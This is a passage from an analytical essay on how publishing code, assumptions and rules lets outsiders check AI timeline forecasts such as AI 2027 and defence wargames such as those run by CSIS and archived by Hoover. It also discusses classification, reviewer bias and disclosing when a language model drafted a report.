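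The most serious error appeared when titotal ran the model backwards. The model multiplies the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and by much more once a superhuman coder exists. When the model was run back to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down at the time. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster.

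titotal blamed an unjustified equation, but Lifland found that the code did not do what he had intended. Halfway to a superhuman coder, with a final multiplier of 8.5, the code took the geometric mean of the two multipliers, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87. Correcting this moved the median date back by nine months.

The critique also covered a graph that the *AI 2027* team had used to show new AI models landing on its predicted curve. The curve did not come from the timelines model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier, while the model used 10 per cent. The forecasters apologised and relabelled the graph, and later found another bug in the code that drew it. They still thought titotal had exaggerated the harm, because the mistaken curve rose faster in 2025 than their model did and so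 made their case look weaker than it was.

Lifland also agreed to drop an argument about delays between training and release after titotal showed that it pointed towards slower progress. titotal had wrongly accused the forecasters of leaving out a parameter that was in one of their tables, and he withdrew the charge.

The forecasters paid titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing all the problems the two found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. In his first reply, in June, Lifland had written that the criticisms would not significantly move the team's overall median, but he later added a note saying they plausibly would.

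### What stayed in dispute

The two sides still disagree about the accelerating curve. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the same few data points, with arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to never. He endorsed none of them. The forecasters replied that they should have given acceleration a probability above 45 per cent. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if it accelerates.

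That argument supports acceleration at some point, but gives little reason to expect it in the next few years. Lifland himself expected substantial acceleration to begin only once AI could do tasks lasting weeks or months, and thought the curve was too steep before then. In its August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, including that disagreement over this curve can produce vastly different dates. The team now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers.

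They also disagree about how such a model should be used. titotal objects to people making life decisions based on a "shoddy toy model" and recommends plans that would hold up even if people are badly wrong about AI. The forecasters answer that without a model, people have only intuition, and they compare their work to military wargames about Taiwan. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay by another reader of the code, adds that doing nothing is also a bet. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the forecasters also favour plans that would work under great uncertainty.

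### Finding errors and getting the answer right

Publishing the code made errors easier to find. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, hundreds of people reviewed the text of *AI 2027* before it appeared, but the nine-month bug remained. Many of them probably never opened the code. Access alone isn't enough, though. The essayist who defended flawed models had opened the code and set the chance of acceleration to nearly zero, but hadn't noticed most of the problems titotal found.

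The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that such work needs traditional peer review. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the public exchange was the peer review, and that it had worked. The exchange was quick, taking less than three months, but titotal had been content to ignore the forecast until it went viral. Few defence exercises will attract a million readers, so a ministry that wants this kind of scrutiny will usually have to pay someone to provide it.

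It is much less clear whether the corrections made the forecast more accurate. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that had supplied some of the original forecasts, notes that two of the three authors "snapped back" in early 2026 after the drift to later dates in 2025. By August the team calculated that a similar but slightly easier milestone would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 per cent of the story's pace. The uncorrected model's median was August 2027, so it may turn out to be closer than the corrected one.

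That would not justify the bug, because a calculation can come out right when one error happens to offset another, and forecasters can't rely on that happening again. Openness improved the forecasters' reasoning by leading them to remove mistakes and replace their weakest measure, but it could not establish how fast AI would improve in 2026.

Publishing the assumptions also lets readers judge how much confidence to place in estimates that agree. Kokotajlo became more confident in August because three ways of estimating the date gave nearly the same answer. In a note, the authors admit that they may have unconsciously chosen figures that fitted their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified model before setting some of his. When the inputs to three methods come from the same person, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates.

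### A method published in words

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published its method for *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, as a written account rather than code. Its team listed 25 factors that could shape the course of AI and kept nine that were fairly independent. One was whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Treating each of the nine as a yes-or-no question gave 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these after comments from 20 experts.

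CFG had assumed that a state-backed arms race would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that rivals might instead settle into a long standoff, so the arms-race scenario now has both endings.

An outsider can check much of this just by reading. The published lists contain 22 factors, not 25. CFG says it excluded worlds where powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, but the code printed beside that explanation describes worlds with inadequate safeguards, which is nearly the opposite.

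A more serious problem is that CFG's scheme has no separate place for a world with a clear Chinese lead, which a defence planner would want. Without a treaty, CFG discards any world in which one developer is a year ahead of all its rivals but America leads China by less than a year. This makes sense if the leading developer is American. If it is Chinese, either the rule discards that world, because America is less than a year ahead, or the world gets the same code as one with a large American lead.

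CFG publishes four rules for discarding combinations, which leave 210 of the 512. The team got from those to ten stories through internal discussion, which outsiders can't rerun. CFG also chose not to give likelihoods, so no critic could show that its dates were nine months off. To its credit, it doesn't present the process as a method that others could replicate. Readers can trace many of CFG's choices, but they can't measure how much a choice affected the results, as readers of the timelines model could.

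### Wargame archives and published rules

Defence researchers have begun to publish the same kinds of material. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* puts all the materials and data from its games into an open archive so that others can replicate and modify the games. Another team could rerun the game about a misfiring ship-defence system with the malfunction on the opponent's side.

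The archive also holds older games, including the Sigma games, in which American officials rehearsed the Vietnam War. Its catalogue, the *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative Collection*, listed 417 objects in July 2025, with the US Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff among the largest sources. Hoover wants researchers to compare large numbers of games, which could show whether a finding holds beyond one group of players. But an object may be a report or a design document rather than a full set of moves, so researchers could probably rerun far fewer than 417 games.

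*Experimental wargames to address the complexity-scarcity GAP* describes SIGNAL, a wargame about conflict between nuclear-armed states, and proposes using its players' recorded moves to build, calibrate and test computer models. Researchers who want language models to stand in for leaders could check the models' choices against such data.

CSIS has gone furthest in publishing the rules of its games. Its *The First Battle of the Next War* describes a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the think tank ran 24 times. In most runs the invasion failed, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The China Project's *Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario* (2023) praises the team for making its methods, assumptions and results public.

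According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, the game's designers used operational and test data to set each missile type's chance of success, so that results did not depend on an expert's opinion. They ran the base case three times and changed the assumptions in the other 21 runs. A reader can see which assumptions changed, but three base runs are too few to show how much the outcome varies by chance.

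CSIS then ran a blockade game 26 times, according to its *Report Launch*. For 21 of those runs, it chose scenarios from a grid of Chinese and American escalation levels, and it marked the cells it had skipped because one side was far too strong. Showing the skipped cells is good practice because critics can then dispute an omission.

Outsiders have already built on the invasion game. *LATTICERUNNER 24.0*, an anonymous hobby simulation, lets visitors set the chance that an American interceptor stops a Chinese anti-ship missile from 5 to 85 per cent, then runs the war thousands of times. Its maker calibrated it to the CSIS findings, so its agreement with them is not independent support, but it shows how easily other people can vary an assumption once it is public.

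Games about military AI are harder to open up in this way. A designer can look up how often a missile has hit its target in tests, but there are no comparable records of how often a tired officer rejects a false AI report in a nuclear crisis. The published rule would have to contain a guess, and the register should label it as one.

### Secrecy, candour and friendly reviewers

Classification is the most obvious obstacle. CSIS justified its game partly by saying that the public cannot examine classified ones, and it based the rules on historical data and operations research. The Institute for Security and Technology set its workshop on nuclear command in hypothetical worlds to avoid classification limits. It could therefore publish the materials, and another group could hold the same workshop, though any reuse requires the institute's written permission.

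But a public or invented figure may be far from the secret one. Officials with clearance could partly address this problem by applying the published rules to the real figures and announcing only whether the conclusion changed. Outsiders would then have to trust only that announcement instead of the whole exercise.

Off-the-record rules are useful because officials who expect to see their remarks in print will probably speak more cautiously. Organisers can still publish each team's moves and reasons under a number, without names. In a game with 29 specialists, however, a role or a turn of phrase may identify someone, so players should agree before the game what the organisers will release, and check their own entries afterwards.

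Publishing some details of an assumption could help an attacker. Disclosing the assumption that all the reviewers read the same summary does little harm, but naming the headquarters where nobody opens the original intelligence would be reckless. Organisers can withhold the name, mark the omission and let a few vetted outsiders see the full entry. However, officials could use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing guesses. Organisers could give readers some protection against this by noting who has seen the withheld part and whether they objected.

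Reviewers who share the writers' views are a problem even when nothing is secret. CFG excluded people who worked directly for industry, but its experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and it took some of its upper limits on computing power from that scenario. If the two projects agree about how fast AI could advance, that is weaker evidence than agreement between independent projects would be.

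The simplest remedy is to invite opponents to criticize the assumptions. The AI Futures Project offers $100 for each error, at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Opponents have biases too, and Mowshowitz hinted that titotal, whose blog often debunks claims about AI, might be biased. Such bias matters less when the files are public, because anyone can check that 4.5 ÷ 0.1 is 45.

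### When a language model writes the report

Readers also need to know which parts of a report a machine produced. Sarma and colleagues disclose that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of their RAND report. This lets readers see that the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose progress the report assesses. Sarma and colleagues don't discuss this connection, although they recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The connection is a reason to have someone check how the report treats those companies, though it doesn't show that the text is biased.

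The organisers of an exercise should publish the model's version, the prompts, the parts it wrote and the corrections people made. A human designer can usually explain where a figure came from, but a language model's answer to the same question a month later may be plausible and have nothing to do with the original choice. The source column of a register should therefore name a document, a dataset or a person who takes responsibility for the guess, and never just the model.

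The same applies to code. The August update to the *AI 2027* forecasts links to a small calculator that the authors call "vibe-coded", meaning an AI wrote the program from their description. Readers can check its output by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes software engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the calculator gives a very different answer for those figures, it has a bug.
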